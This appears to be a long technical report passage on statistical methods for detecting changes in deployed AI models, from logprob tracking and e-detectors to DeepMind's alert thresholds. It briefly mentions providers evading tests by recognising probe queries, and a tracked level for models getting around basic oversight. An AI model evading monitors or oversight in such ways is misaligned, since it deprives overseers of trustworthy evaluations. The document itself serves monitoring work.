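All three methods require a complete set of p-values, but a monitoring team has to decide about each hour's results before it has the next hour's. It could apply Benjamini-Hochberg separately every hour, but when no endpoint has changed, each hourly set has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Over 120 days, about 144 of the 2,880 sets would contain a false alarm. With 37 real changes, at least 80% of the alarms would be false, although the method limits the false discovery rate to 5% within each hour.

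*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods for tests that arrive one after another. The simplest, alpha-spending, divides a total error probability of, say, 5% across an endless series of tests. Each test gets a smaller share than the one before, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. This limits the family-wise error rate however many tests are run, but later tests have almost no chance of detecting anything.

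Alpha-investing methods allow a team to earn back some of the budget. Each test costs a little, and each alarm pays something in. If the aim is to limit the share of false alarms, this makes sense, because a larger number of alarms can include more false ones. LORD++, which Robertson and colleagues describe as the online counterpart of Benjamini-Hochberg, sets the level for test t to

α(t) = w₀γ(t) + (α − w₀)γ(t − τ₁) + α[γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …]

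Here α is the target false discovery rate, w₀ is the starting budget, and τ₁, τ₂, … are the positions of earlier alarms. The numbers γ(1), γ(2), … add up to 1 and never increase, and they determine how fast the method uses each addition to the budget.

A simple choice is γ(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), with α at 5% and w₀ at 2.5%. The first test then has a level of 1.25%. If there are no alarms, the level falls to 0.00025% by test 100. If test 100 raises an alarm, the level returns to 1.25% for test 101. After each later alarm, the next test has a level of at least 2.5%.

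With 189 tests an hour, this schedule would lower the significance level to about one in 800 million by the end of a first day without alarms. The schedule that the review recommends declines more slowly, but rare changes remain a problem for any such method. In the review's simulations, between 1% and 90% of the tests had a real effect, and LORD++ performed much better than alpha-spending except when real effects were very rare. For the 189 endpoints, only about one test in 10,000 coincided with the start of a suspected change, so there would be few alarms to replenish the budget.

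The false discovery rate and the average run length also conflict. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any detector with a finite average run length has a false discovery rate of 100% in the worst case. If no endpoint ever changes and the team stops at the first alarm, the only alarm is false, so the false discovery rate is 100% however long that alarm took to arrive.

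A detector can avoid this only if it has a good chance of never raising a false alarm. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe versions of CUSUM that do this by raising their alarm thresholds over time. If a change comes late, the threshold is already high, so detection can take a long time. This is a bad tradeoff for safety monitoring, because a model's second year in use may matter as much as its first month.

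Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience, which divides the error rate by the expected monitoring time. A team that plans to monitor for 2,880 hours and accepts a 10% false discovery rate would set the limit at 0.1/2,880 per hour. If nothing changed, the first false alarm on any endpoint would take at least 28,800 hours on average, or 3.3 years.

A rougher method may be enough in practice. Halme and Koivunen point out that setting a separate average run length for each stream limits the number of false alarms over time but not their share of all alarms. A team can estimate that share if it knows roughly how often real changes occur. With one false alarm per endpoint every ten years, 189 endpoints produce about 19 false alarms a year. At the rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint, they also produce about 163 real alarms, so about 10% of alarms would be false.

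### When tests depend on one another

The hourly tests are far from independent. Two consecutive tests of an endpoint share 47 of their 48 replies, so one odd reply can affect two days of results. Endpoints from the same company may also share servers, so a hardware change can affect many of them at once. This dependence weakens some of the guarantees more than others.

| Method | What it limits | Effect of dependence |
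|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm, alpha-spending | chance of any false alarm | none, the guarantee still holds |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | expected share of false alarms | holds for some kinds of positive dependence, otherwise needs stricter cutoffs |
| LORD++ | expected share of false alarms in an endless series | full guarantee requires independence |
| Error over patience | error relative to monitoring time | holds if each endpoint's detector stays valid given the data from all endpoints |

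Positive dependence means, roughly, that the p-values tend to be low or high together. For other kinds of dependence, *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) describes a correction that divides the Benjamini-Hochberg level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. The divisor is 2.7 for eight endpoints and 5.8 for 189. In the eight-endpoint example above, only endpoint A would still raise an alarm, which is one fewer alarm than with Holm, even though Holm gives a stronger guarantee.

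Dependence between p-values causes more trouble for the online methods. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) proves its main guarantee for independent p-values and gives extra conditions for the general case. LORD++ has a weaker guarantee, on the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms, which requires only that each p-value is valid given the earlier decisions. Overlapping groups of replies break even that condition, because a low p-value at noon makes another one likely at one o'clock. Advanced online methods for the family-wise error rate have similar limits. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) proposes versions that work under any dependence, but their guarantee is asymptotic and may not hold exactly in a short series.

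A team could remove the overlap by testing each endpoint once every 48 hours. This would reduce the 375,000 tests to about 7,800, but a change could then fall in the middle of a group and be harder to detect. Dependence between endpoints would remain, so an investigator should treat several alarms from one company on the same day as one event until evidence shows otherwise.

### What a logprob alarm says about capability

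An alarm shows that the output for the letter "x" has changed, but not why, or whether the model has become more capable. On one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because someone had made a superficial change to the software that converts tokens into text. S measures how far the probabilities moved, and nobody has shown that a larger S means a larger gain in ability.

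Logprob tracking also can't detect gains that come from outside the endpoint, such as a different harness, a better prompt or a larger token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, but an unchanged model has the same logprobs whichever harness a customer uses. Tracking can also miss changes in a company's own app. In 2025, someone altered the system prompt of xAI's Grok on the social network X in three incidents, and a test of the API might not have detected them.

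A fault that affects few requests is almost as hard to find. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, as in the first weeks of Claude's routing fault, there is an 18% chance that at least one of 24 hourly queries will be misrouted. A single misrouted reply would make up 1/24 of the average, so its logprobs would have to differ by 24 to bring S to 1.0.

A company that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test queries and answer them from the old model, or it could block them. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies. The rule stopped the one-token query there, though nothing suggests this was its purpose.

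### Detection without log probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned logprobs. A later method by some of the same researchers, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the reply itself. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same first token, but on a border input tiny variations in the calculation can change which token it gives. Even a small change to the weights is likely to break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

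The researchers find border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. They record 50 replies to each border input as a reference and later compare new replies with it.

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token appears in the reference but not in the new replies, or in the new replies but not in the reference. If two tokens are equally likely and no others occur, n new replies from an unchanged model all contain the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. With three replies, the chance of a false alarm is 25%. It takes 11 replies to reduce that chance to 0.1%, and 24 to reach the Bonferroni cutoff for 375,000 tests.

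In their own monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues used three new replies a day to each of up to five prompts. To avoid false alarms, they averaged the results over the prompts and reported a change only if the replies had stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four. This filters out brief disturbances but delays each alarm by four days. In 23 days, they found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. The public changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a newer one with twice as many parameters.

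Checking a model hourly with border inputs would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, about 16 times as much as logprob tracking. This method had an AUC of 0.9 on a set of altered models similar to the earlier set. The best alternative that also used only the model's replies cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Border inputs are specific to each model, so the team may have to search for new ones after every change.

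*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids the search by using the same prompts for all models, but each check takes 800 short requests. The system combines the p-values from successive checks into one running measure of evidence, using methods related to e-processes. In controlled tests, it detected a new model version or a compressed model at the next check. Detecting a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks.

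One of its alarms led to a rare confirmation from a provider. In December 2025, the hosting company Parasail said it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but a hardware change is no reason to expect a more capable model. At another company, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model in November 2025 raised an alarm. Such a detector is useless as a trigger on an endpoint whose behavior keeps changing.

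### A cheap trigger for a full probe

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using logprob tracking to decide when to start a more thorough investigation, which for capability monitoring would be a full probe in a fixed harness. A weekly probe of 50 coding tasks at MarginLab's prices costs $5,200 to $7,800 a year per endpoint. A paired test on 1,000 tasks, enough to detect a 3-point change, costs $2,000 to $3,000. If a team runs the paired test once at the start and again after each suspected change, at 0.86 changes a year, the first year costs about $3,700 to $5,600, plus 14 cents for the logprob tracking.

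The trigger also reduces false alarms about capability. Weekly probes of 189 endpoints at the 5% level would produce about 490 false alarms a year. If the team probes an endpoint only after a suspected change, it would run about 163 probes a year and get about 8 false alarms.

A false alarm from the trigger leads to only one unnecessary probe, so a team can accept a fairly high false discovery rate at this stage. If half of all triggers were false, the team would run about 325 probes a year instead of 163. Limiting the chance of even one false trigger would make the detector less sensitive to prevent a fairly minor mistake. The limit of 1.0 for S may also be too high for safety monitoring. A team could test this by applying the detector to pairs of model versions known to differ in capability.

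The paired test needs results from before the change, but the old version may be gone by the time the trigger goes off. The team therefore has to run the full probe when it starts monitoring an endpoint and keep the result for every task. After a series of small updates, the team should compare the newest version with the first one as well as the previous one, or several gains of 2 points could pass without an alarm.

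Outsiders benefit most from this arrangement, because they don't know when a company updates a model. A developer can run a probe before each planned update, so logprob tracking mainly helps it catch unplanned changes. Both groups still need some probes on a fixed schedule, because a better harness or prompt will never set off the trigger. Four 50-task probes a year would add $400 to $600 per endpoint.

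## Evaluations that stay valid when checked at any time

Evaluators usually look at the score before a test is finished. Results arrive one by one or in batches, and when a coding task costs $2 to $3, evaluators have good reason to stop as soon as the answer seems clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes how people who run leaderboards cut an evaluation short when the ranking looks settled and extend it when two models look close.

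Checking results repeatedly makes ordinary significance tests produce more false positives. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs. When the same methods were applied only once, at a point chosen in advance, they made false claims in fewer than 4% of runs. The increase is smaller for a single comparison, where ten evenly spaced looks raise a 5% error rate to about 19%. Ten independent rounds would raise it to 40%, but successive looks share most of their data, so the error rate grows more slowly, though it does grow with every look.

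### Wald's test and its two boundaries

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the classic remedy, the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator chooses two pass rates in advance, such as a baseline of 30% and an alternative of 50%. After each task, the evaluator divides the probability of the result under the alternative by its probability under the baseline, and multiplies a running product by this ratio. With these rates, a pass multiplies the product by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and a failure multiplies it by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71.

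The test ends when the total crosses one of two boundaries. The evaluator concludes that the pass rate has risen if the total crosses the upper boundary, and that it hasn't if the total crosses the lower one. Wald proposed placing the boundaries at (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the false-alarm rate and β is the miss rate. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the boundaries are 16 and 0.21, so the evaluator can declare a rise after six passes in a row or rule one out after five failures in a row.

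By Wald's formulas, this test takes an average of about 16 tasks if the rate is still 30% and about 22 if it is 50%. A fixed-size test with nearly the same error rates needs 36 tasks in both cases. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer tasks on average.

The boundaries are approximate because the last result usually takes the total past a boundary instead of exactly to it. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the false-alarm rate can be as high as α/(1 − β), which is 6.25% here. Boundaries at 1/α and β, or 20 and 0.2, keep both error rates within their limits but require a few more tasks.

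A bigger difficulty for capability monitoring is that the test needs a stated alternative. It decides between 30% and 50%, and a model at 38% is closer to 30%. At any true rate below 39.7%, failures pull the total down faster than passes push it up. If the model has improved to 38%, the test will conclude about seven times in ten that nothing has changed, and a safety team rarely knows in advance how large a gain to expect. (CUSUM has the same weakness, since its user also has to choose a rate to detect.)

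### Betting against an unchanged model

Newer methods describe the evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before each task, that the model will do better than its baseline p₀. After the task, the wealth W changes as follows:

W(new) = W(old) × (1 + L(x − p₀))

Here x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and L is the stake, between 0 and 1/p₀. If the true pass rate is exactly p₀, the average of x − p₀ is zero and the game is fair. If the pass rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. Wealth is therefore expected to grow only if the pass rate has risen above p₀. Statisticians call such a measure an e-process, meaning that it is never negative and that, as long as the model hasn't improved, its expected value is at most 1 whenever someone decides to stop.

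The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability of *ever* reaching 1/α in a fair or unfavourable game is at most α. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and plans to stop on reaching 20. If they reached 20 more than 5% of the time, their expected final wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. That is impossible, because the expected final wealth in a fair or unfavourable game can't exceed the starting wealth.

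The inequality covers the whole path of the wealth, however long it is, so checking the wealth after every task doesn't make it more likely to reach 20. A team can also decide to run another 30 tasks because the wealth is at 12, a choice that would invalidate an ordinary test. The only firm rule is that the gambler must fix each stake before seeing the result it applies to.

Take a baseline of 30% and a true rate of 50%. The stake that makes wealth grow fastest is

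L = (p − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)) = 0.2/0.21 = 0.95.

A pass then multiplies wealth by 1.67 and a failure by 0.71, as in Wald's test, so choosing a stake also chooses an alternative. The logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of 0.5 × ln 1.67 + 0.5 × ln 0.71 = 0.087 per task. It has to reach ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 34 tasks, plus two or three because the wealth overshoots 20. But the number varies widely, with half of the runs raising the alarm by task 28 and roughly one in ten needing more than 70. Smaller gains take much longer to detect. With the best stake for each, a rise to 40% takes about 133 tasks and a rise to 35% about 520.

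A wrong stake slows the test but doesn't affect the limit on false alarms. The table gives the approximate average number of tasks until an alarm for three stakes, ignoring the overshoot.

| Stake L | Effect of a pass | Effect of a failure | True rate 40% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | × 1.33 | × 0.86 | 133 | 45 |
| 0.95 | × 1.67 | × 0.71 | about 1,200 | 34 |
| 1.90 | × 2.33 | × 0.43 | may never come | may never come |

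When the best amount to bet is uncertain, betting too little is safer than betting too much. Betting twice the best amount eliminates the growth, because one pass and one failure then cancel exactly, while betting half the best amount requires only 11 extra tasks.

The gambler can also split the money between several stakes. Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers with different stakes. With two gamblers, at 0.48 and 0.95, the more successful one has to reach 40 instead of 20, so detecting a rise to 50% takes at most about 42 tasks and detecting a rise to 40% takes at most about 163. The extra tasks seem worthwhile to avoid having to guess the size of the change.

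### The price against a test of fixed size

A fixed test of 36 tasks detects the rise from 30% to 50% in 80% of cases. The wealth test at its best stake detects it in 64% of cases by the 36th task. It needs a little over 50 tasks to reach 80%, though it often stops well before that.

| Test, all with about 80% power | Average tasks if the rate is still 30% | Average tasks if the rate is now 50% |
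|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 36 | 36 |
| Wald's test with two boundaries | about 16 | about 22 |
| Wealth test, stopped after 52 tasks | about 51 | about 31 |

Wald's test can conclude that nothing has changed, which suits a single decision, such as whether to approve an update. It is less suited to continuous monitoring, because the model stays in use after the test ends. If the team restarts the test after each result of no change, every restart carries a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

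Overshoot accounts for part of the extra testing. In this example, the lifetime risk of a false alarm is about 4%, so the test leaves about a fifth of its 5% allowance unused. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of it by capping the wealth at 20 and making the earlier bets slightly more generous, and they prove that their test never stops later than the original.

The penalty also depends on when people look. On real results from 395 language models, Khosravi and Huo compared their method with the strongest fixed-size procedure at a single planned look halfway through each of six benchmarks. Their method did as well or better on five and trailed by four percentage points on the sixth, though at earlier looks the fixed procedures confirmed more differences. The method saved the most testing on models whose rank was obvious. Settling which of the 395 were in the top three on one benchmark took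 6.2% of a full evaluation, but 31% when the comparison included only the twenty best models. *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey from October 2026, likewise warns that separating two closely matched models may take almost the whole benchmark.

Evaluators might need even fewer tasks if they choose the most informative ones first. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on simulated models answering 500 questions. They used older models' records to predict which questions a new model would get right, and kept a running range of the pass rates that the bets had not yet ruled out at the 5% level. They stopped testing when the range narrowed to a target width, and tried targets from 5 to 15 percentage points.

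No rule for choosing questions was best in all five scenarios, and random selection was competitive in every one. When the new model differed a lot from its predecessors, the predictions were poor and the range shrank more slowly. Safety teams are most interested in such models, so they should not count on large savings from clever selection. The study is small, with 16 runs per scenario. The paper calls its computing method a heuristic because it checks only a grid of possible pass rates, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply.

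### Changes that come late

A single e-process works well if the change is present from the start. If the model improves only after months of monitoring, the gambler has been losing money all that time. At a stake of 0.95 and a true pass rate of 30%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by 0.082 per task. After 1,000 unchanged tasks, or 20 weekly rounds of 50, the typical wealth is about 10⁻³⁶. If the pass rate then jumps to 50%, the gambler must first win this back, so the alarm takes about 980 tasks instead of 34, nearly as long as the period before the change.

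Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by sending in a new gambler at every task, each with one fresh unit. An e-detector is the combined wealth M of all the gamblers who have joined so far:

M(new) = (1 + L(x − p₀)) × (M(old) + 1)

Whenever the change happens, a new gambler has just arrived with a full unit and no losses. The team doesn't need a separate account for each gambler, because the formula updates their combined total in one step. A second version tracks only the most successful gambler, much as a CUSUM resets at zero. At the same alarm threshold, it never raises an alarm before the version that uses the total, but evaluators who know the baseline distribution well can safely lower its threshold.

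The total will eventually reach any height even if nothing changes, because new money keeps arriving. But money doesn't grow on average in a fair game, so reaching 13,000 units takes at least 13,000 arrivals on average. Shin and colleagues prove that with an alarm at height H, the average run length is at least H tasks. With weekly rounds of 50 tasks, a height of 13,000 gives an average of at least five years between false alarms. The detection delay for a rise to 50% is about 109 tasks by the same rough calculation as before, and at most 133 by their formula. The team would learn of the change within three rounds, whether it came in the first month or the fourth year.

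The method also works for scores other than pass or fail, as long as their range is known. Shin and colleagues, for example, applied it to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points. They set the alarm threshold to allow at least 1,000 games between false alarms, which is more than ten regular seasons. The detector found an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. The same approach could work for a probe that gives partial credit.

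### What the restarts give up

A single e-process limits the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life to 5%, while an e-detector guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms. If false alarms occur randomly at a constant average rate of one every five years, the chance of at least one is about 18% in the first year and 63% over five years.

Shin and colleagues note that a team can still keep the lifetime guarantee by giving later gamblers less money, so that all the starting sums total at most one unit. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. If the gambler who joins at task j gets 1/(j(j + 1)) of a unit, a rise to 50% takes about 190 tasks to detect when it comes after 1,000 tasks, and about 250 when it comes after 10,000 (nearly four years of weekly rounds). That is about twice the delay of the ordinary e-detector, but far shorter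 than the single gambler's.

The lifetime limit seems worth a few extra weeks of delay if an alarm automatically withdraws a model from customers, but the shorter delay is worth more if an alarm only starts a larger round of testing.

### A monitor that continues through model swaps

So far we have treated the 30% baseline as known, but in practice someone has to measure it, and measure it again after each deliberate change. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, built a monitor that handles this for a question-answering service that looks up documents before it answers. The service returns a short set of possible answers, and a miss is a set that doesn't contain the correct one. For each new configuration, the operator tests the service on fresh labelled questions and calculates an upper bound on its miss rate, called the allowance. The gambler then bets that the miss rate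 exceeds the allowance.

A single betting process runs through all the configurations without restarting. The total chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of two error budgets, one for the betting and one for allowances that are wrong by chance. Every attempt to measure an allowance uses some of the second budget, even if the operator discards the result. Otherwise, the operator could repeat the measurement until it gave a convenient number.

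In the main experiment, a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In runs with a switch, the questions changed to a single subject after the first 500. A separate audit had identified the harmful switches, which were those that pushed the miss rate above the allowance. The monitor had a total false-alarm budget of 5%. It raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful switch. It raised no alarms in the 222 runs with a harmless switch or no switch.

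A second experiment replaced the model with one a third of its size. With fresh calibration questions for the incoming model, the average miss rate was 9.9%, just under the 10% target. Reusing the outgoing model's scores raised it to 16.4%. When the questions also changed, the default monitor detected the shift after the swap in 88% to 89% of runs. However, with 100 calibration questions, the allowance was 17.5%, so the monitor would not be expected to raise an alarm at a miss rate of 16.4%.

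The same tradeoff applies to a capability probe, where the gambler bets on passes. Suppose a model passed 150 of 500 baseline attempts, and the total false-alarm limit of 10% is split equally between the bets and the upper bound on the baseline pass rate. That bound is about 33.4%. Detecting a rise to 50% takes about 51 tasks if the bets use this bound, compared with 34 if they use the observed rate of 30%. A more precise baseline would eliminate most of the 17 extra tasks.

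Dubey and Huo also compared their method with CUSUM. They gave CUSUM the true miss rate after the change and tuned it for 5,000 questions. When misses rose slightly, from 10% to 12.3%, CUSUM and a related method detected 92% to 94% of changes, while the default betting monitor detected 76%. For rises to 14.6% or more, CUSUM and a simpler version of the betting monitor performed equally well. But when a stream with no change continued to 20,000 questions, the tuned methods raised false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs, while the simpler betting monitor did so in 3.6%, within its 5% limit.

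Keeping the evidence through each change also helped detect late faults. In one simulation, the operator changed the configuration every 1,000 questions, and a fault appeared after 50,000 harmless questions. The monitor that never reset detected 99.8% of the faults. Two versions that restarted at each change, using part of the error budget each time, detected 27.0% and 90.6%. The default monitor can detect late faults because it includes bets with many different starting times. This is an argument against restarting the monitor whenever a developer ships an update.

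### Repeated verdicts on programs that rewrite themselves

Some AI systems now propose changes to their own prompts or code and keep the ones that score better. A wrong decision in one round affects all later rounds. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called BranchCert on six series of eight rounds, in which Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt, with eight candidate prompts per round. To be accepted, a candidate had to beat the current prompt by at least 2 points on 1,500 mathematics tasks and lose no more than 2 points on 1,500 general-knowledge questions.

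Testing all nine prompts on all 3,000 tasks takes 27,000 runs per round. BranchCert runs the tasks in a random order, uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the new ones, and bets only on the differences between prediction and result. It reached a verdict after 19.4% of the runs on average, compared with 39.9% for a method that waits until the untested tasks can no longer change the answer. Replaying each of the 48 rounds in eight different orders produced 384 verdicts, none of them wrong. In 41 of the 48 rounds, the correct verdict was that no candidate was good enough.

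A form of alpha-spending divides a total error limit of 5% among the rounds, with 3.0% for the first round and 0.05% for the eighth.

Wang and colleagues also tried a common shortcut, which accepts the first candidate that does better on three random mathematics tasks without doing worse on a few control questions. In 58% of runs, the shortcut accepted a candidate that didn't qualify. When it controlled its own process, 18 of the 22 changes it accepted were bad, and the final prompts did slightly worse at mathematics than the original. The process controlled by BranchCert gained 11 points with the same computing budget.

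A team searching for better harnesses makes the same kind of repeated decision and could use the same tool. The savings depend on how hard the comparison is. On published scores for 95 models, with candidates chosen to be close to the current model, BranchCert without the predictions saved only 9% over the cautious method when the required gain was 2 points, but 57% when it was 10. Fewer runs don't always save time. In one live test that began with small batches, BranchCert took about as long as running everything, because the hardware works best with large batches.

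### When the same tasks come round again

All of these guarantees hold only if an unchanged model's chance of passing the next task, given everything seen so far, is no higher than p₀. The order of the tasks can break this condition. Suppose a model always solves 15 tasks of a 50-task probe and never solves the other 35, so its pass rate is exactly 30%. If the 15 easy tasks come first, the gambler's wealth passes 20 after six of them, which causes a false alarm every time.

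Shuffling the tasks fixes most of this. When Wang and colleagues replaced the random order with a fixed one, the share of wrong verdicts on the published scores rose from 0.5% to 20.8%. Shuffling still requires a small correction because each task comes up only once per round. If the first ten results are all failures, all 15 easy tasks are among the remaining 40, so the fair price for the next bet is 37.5%. Khosravi and Huo update the price this way after each task. They also draw the order at random before testing begins and record it, so that nobody can rearrange the tasks later.

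The one real advantage of repeating tasks is that the gambler can bet only on the direction of the flips, with p₀ at 50% as in McNemar's test. If one task in ten flips after an update and 65% of the flips are gains, the alarm takes about 66 flips, or 660 tasks, to go off.

But each baseline result can be used for only one comparison of this kind. A borderline task that happened to fail in the baseline round can change only from fail to pass, and it will do so repeatedly in later rounds even though the model has not changed. Evaluators need either to rerun the old model for every comparison or to estimate each task's pass rate from many baseline attempts.

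Rerunning a test can also change the scores behind a verdict. When Wang and colleagues regenerated all the responses in one round at temperature 0, about 6% of the scores changed. Their guarantee applies to the scores as first recorded, so a verdict can be correct for those scores and still depend partly on random variation between runs.

No betting scheme can correct for tasks that have leaked into a model's training data. The pass rate on those tasks has risen, so the wealth grows and the alarm is statistically correct, but the model may be no better at anything else. Khosravi and Huo state that their guarantee does not cover such contamination. After an alarm, a team should therefore run fresh tasks of the same kind, with a new gambler who starts from one unit.

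## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The methods described so far detect a change from a baseline. A developer also needs to know how close a model is to a dangerous level of ability, early enough to build stronger safeguards. For this purpose, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level. The gap between an alert threshold and the dangerous level, called the safety buffer, allows for the progress that models will make before the next test.

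Google DeepMind's rules for alert thresholds are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April. They still seem to be in force, because its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the same kinds of capability level.

### Critical levels, tracked levels and alerts

A critical capability level is the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. To set one, Google DeepMind works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then looks for the smallest set of abilities the model would need. The framework has critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

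Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. There are two so far, one for CBRN threats and one for a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. Cyberattacks have no tracked level. The framework gives no figure, in deaths or money, that separates significant from severe harm, so an outsider would struggle to tell which level applies.

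Early warning evaluations are tests of dangerous abilities that show how close a model is to a critical or tracked level. Only critical levels have alert thresholds. A model that reaches an alert threshold may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind based the threshold on a set of evaluations. Under version 3.1, the company may also use expert judgement and other sources, so an alert threshold need not be a score. Experts can then raise an alarm about something the tests missed, but outsiders can't easily check whether the company has followed its own rule.

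After an alarm, the company has to assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. The critical level also has a margin, because if the company can't rule out that a model has reached it, it labels the model as having reached it and applies the corresponding safeguards.

### When a new version needs a full assessment

Google DeepMind fully assesses every new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases to small groups such as trusted testers. A later version gets another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if the company believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition seems to be new, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025)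 mentions only the first.

The company checks for a material change by looking at a version's origin, size and general benchmark scores after each round of post-training, and it may also run shortened early warning evaluations. It compares the version with the last one that had a full assessment. Because this baseline stays fixed until the next full assessment, small gains across several versions add up in the comparison.

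The test leaves a lot to judgement, though. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) reported no material increase over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the framework's domains. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reached the same conclusion in July, although the new model scored 49% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, compared with 12% for 3.1 Pro. On MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering, the score rose from 42.6% to 63.9%.

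AI research is one of the framework's domains, so a 21-point gain on machine learning engineering looks relevant. The company may still be right, because the lower of its two critical levels for AI research requires that a model has substantially sped up AI progress, and a model can get much better at set exercises without doing that. A score on RE-Bench, the research test used for Gemini 3.1 Pro, would settle the matter, but the card doesn't give one. The assessment the company relied on was five months old by July.

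### A formula for the safety buffer

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states the assumption behind the buffer, which is that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model the company develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. The framework gives no formula, but this assumption implies one.

Suppose a team sees no alarm today. It won't test again until the next round, and if an alarm comes then, new safeguards will take some more time to build. Capability keeps growing throughout. The team therefore needs an alarm today for any model that would reach the critical level within that whole period. The measured score may also be lower than the true one, so the threshold has to come down a little further:

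alert threshold = critical level − growth per month × (months to next test + months to respond) − allowance for test noise

Take a probe on which a score of 80 corresponds to the critical level. Scores grow by 2 points a month, the team tests every three months (close to the interval in the framework's first version), and safeguards take one month. The standard error of a score is 4 points. If the team accepts a 5% chance of a miss, the noise allowance is 1.645 standard errors, and the threshold is

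80 − 2 × (3 + 1) − 1.645 × 4 = 80 − 8 − 6.6 = 65.4.

The alarm threshold should therefore be about 65, because a model with a true score of 72, which would reach 80 in four months, has a 95% chance of scoring above 65.4 today. The remaining 5% is the chance of a miss, whereas in most of the earlier examples 5% was the chance of a false alarm.

The next table follows a model that starts at 60 and improves steadily.

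| Month | True score | Chance of an alarm in this round | Months until the score reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 9% | 10 |
| 3 | 66 | 56% | 7 |
| 6 | 72 | 95% | 4 |
| 9 | 78 | 99.9% | 1 |

If the errors in different rounds are independent, the chance that the first three rounds all miss is only about 2%. On average, the first alarm comes six months before the critical level. That is much longer than the one month needed to respond, but a team that tests only every three months with a noisy score can't get reliable warning without some very early alarms.

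Changing one input at a time shows what each is worth.

| Change to the example | Alert threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 65.4 |
| Growth of 4 points a month | 57.4 |
| A test every 6 months | 59.4 |
| A test every month | 69.4 |
| 3 months to respond | 61.4 |
| Standard error of 2 points | 68.7 |

Growth is the hardest input to estimate. Two rounds three months apart, each with a standard error of 4 points, give a growth rate with a standard error of 1.9 points a month, about as large as the growth. A team needs a longer test history or someone else's data to estimate the rate more precisely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% at the time of the report. If that took about 20 months, growth was about 2 points a month. Even with a standard error of 1 point a month, the uncertainty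 over four months is 4 points, as large as the test noise, and the threshold drops to about 63.

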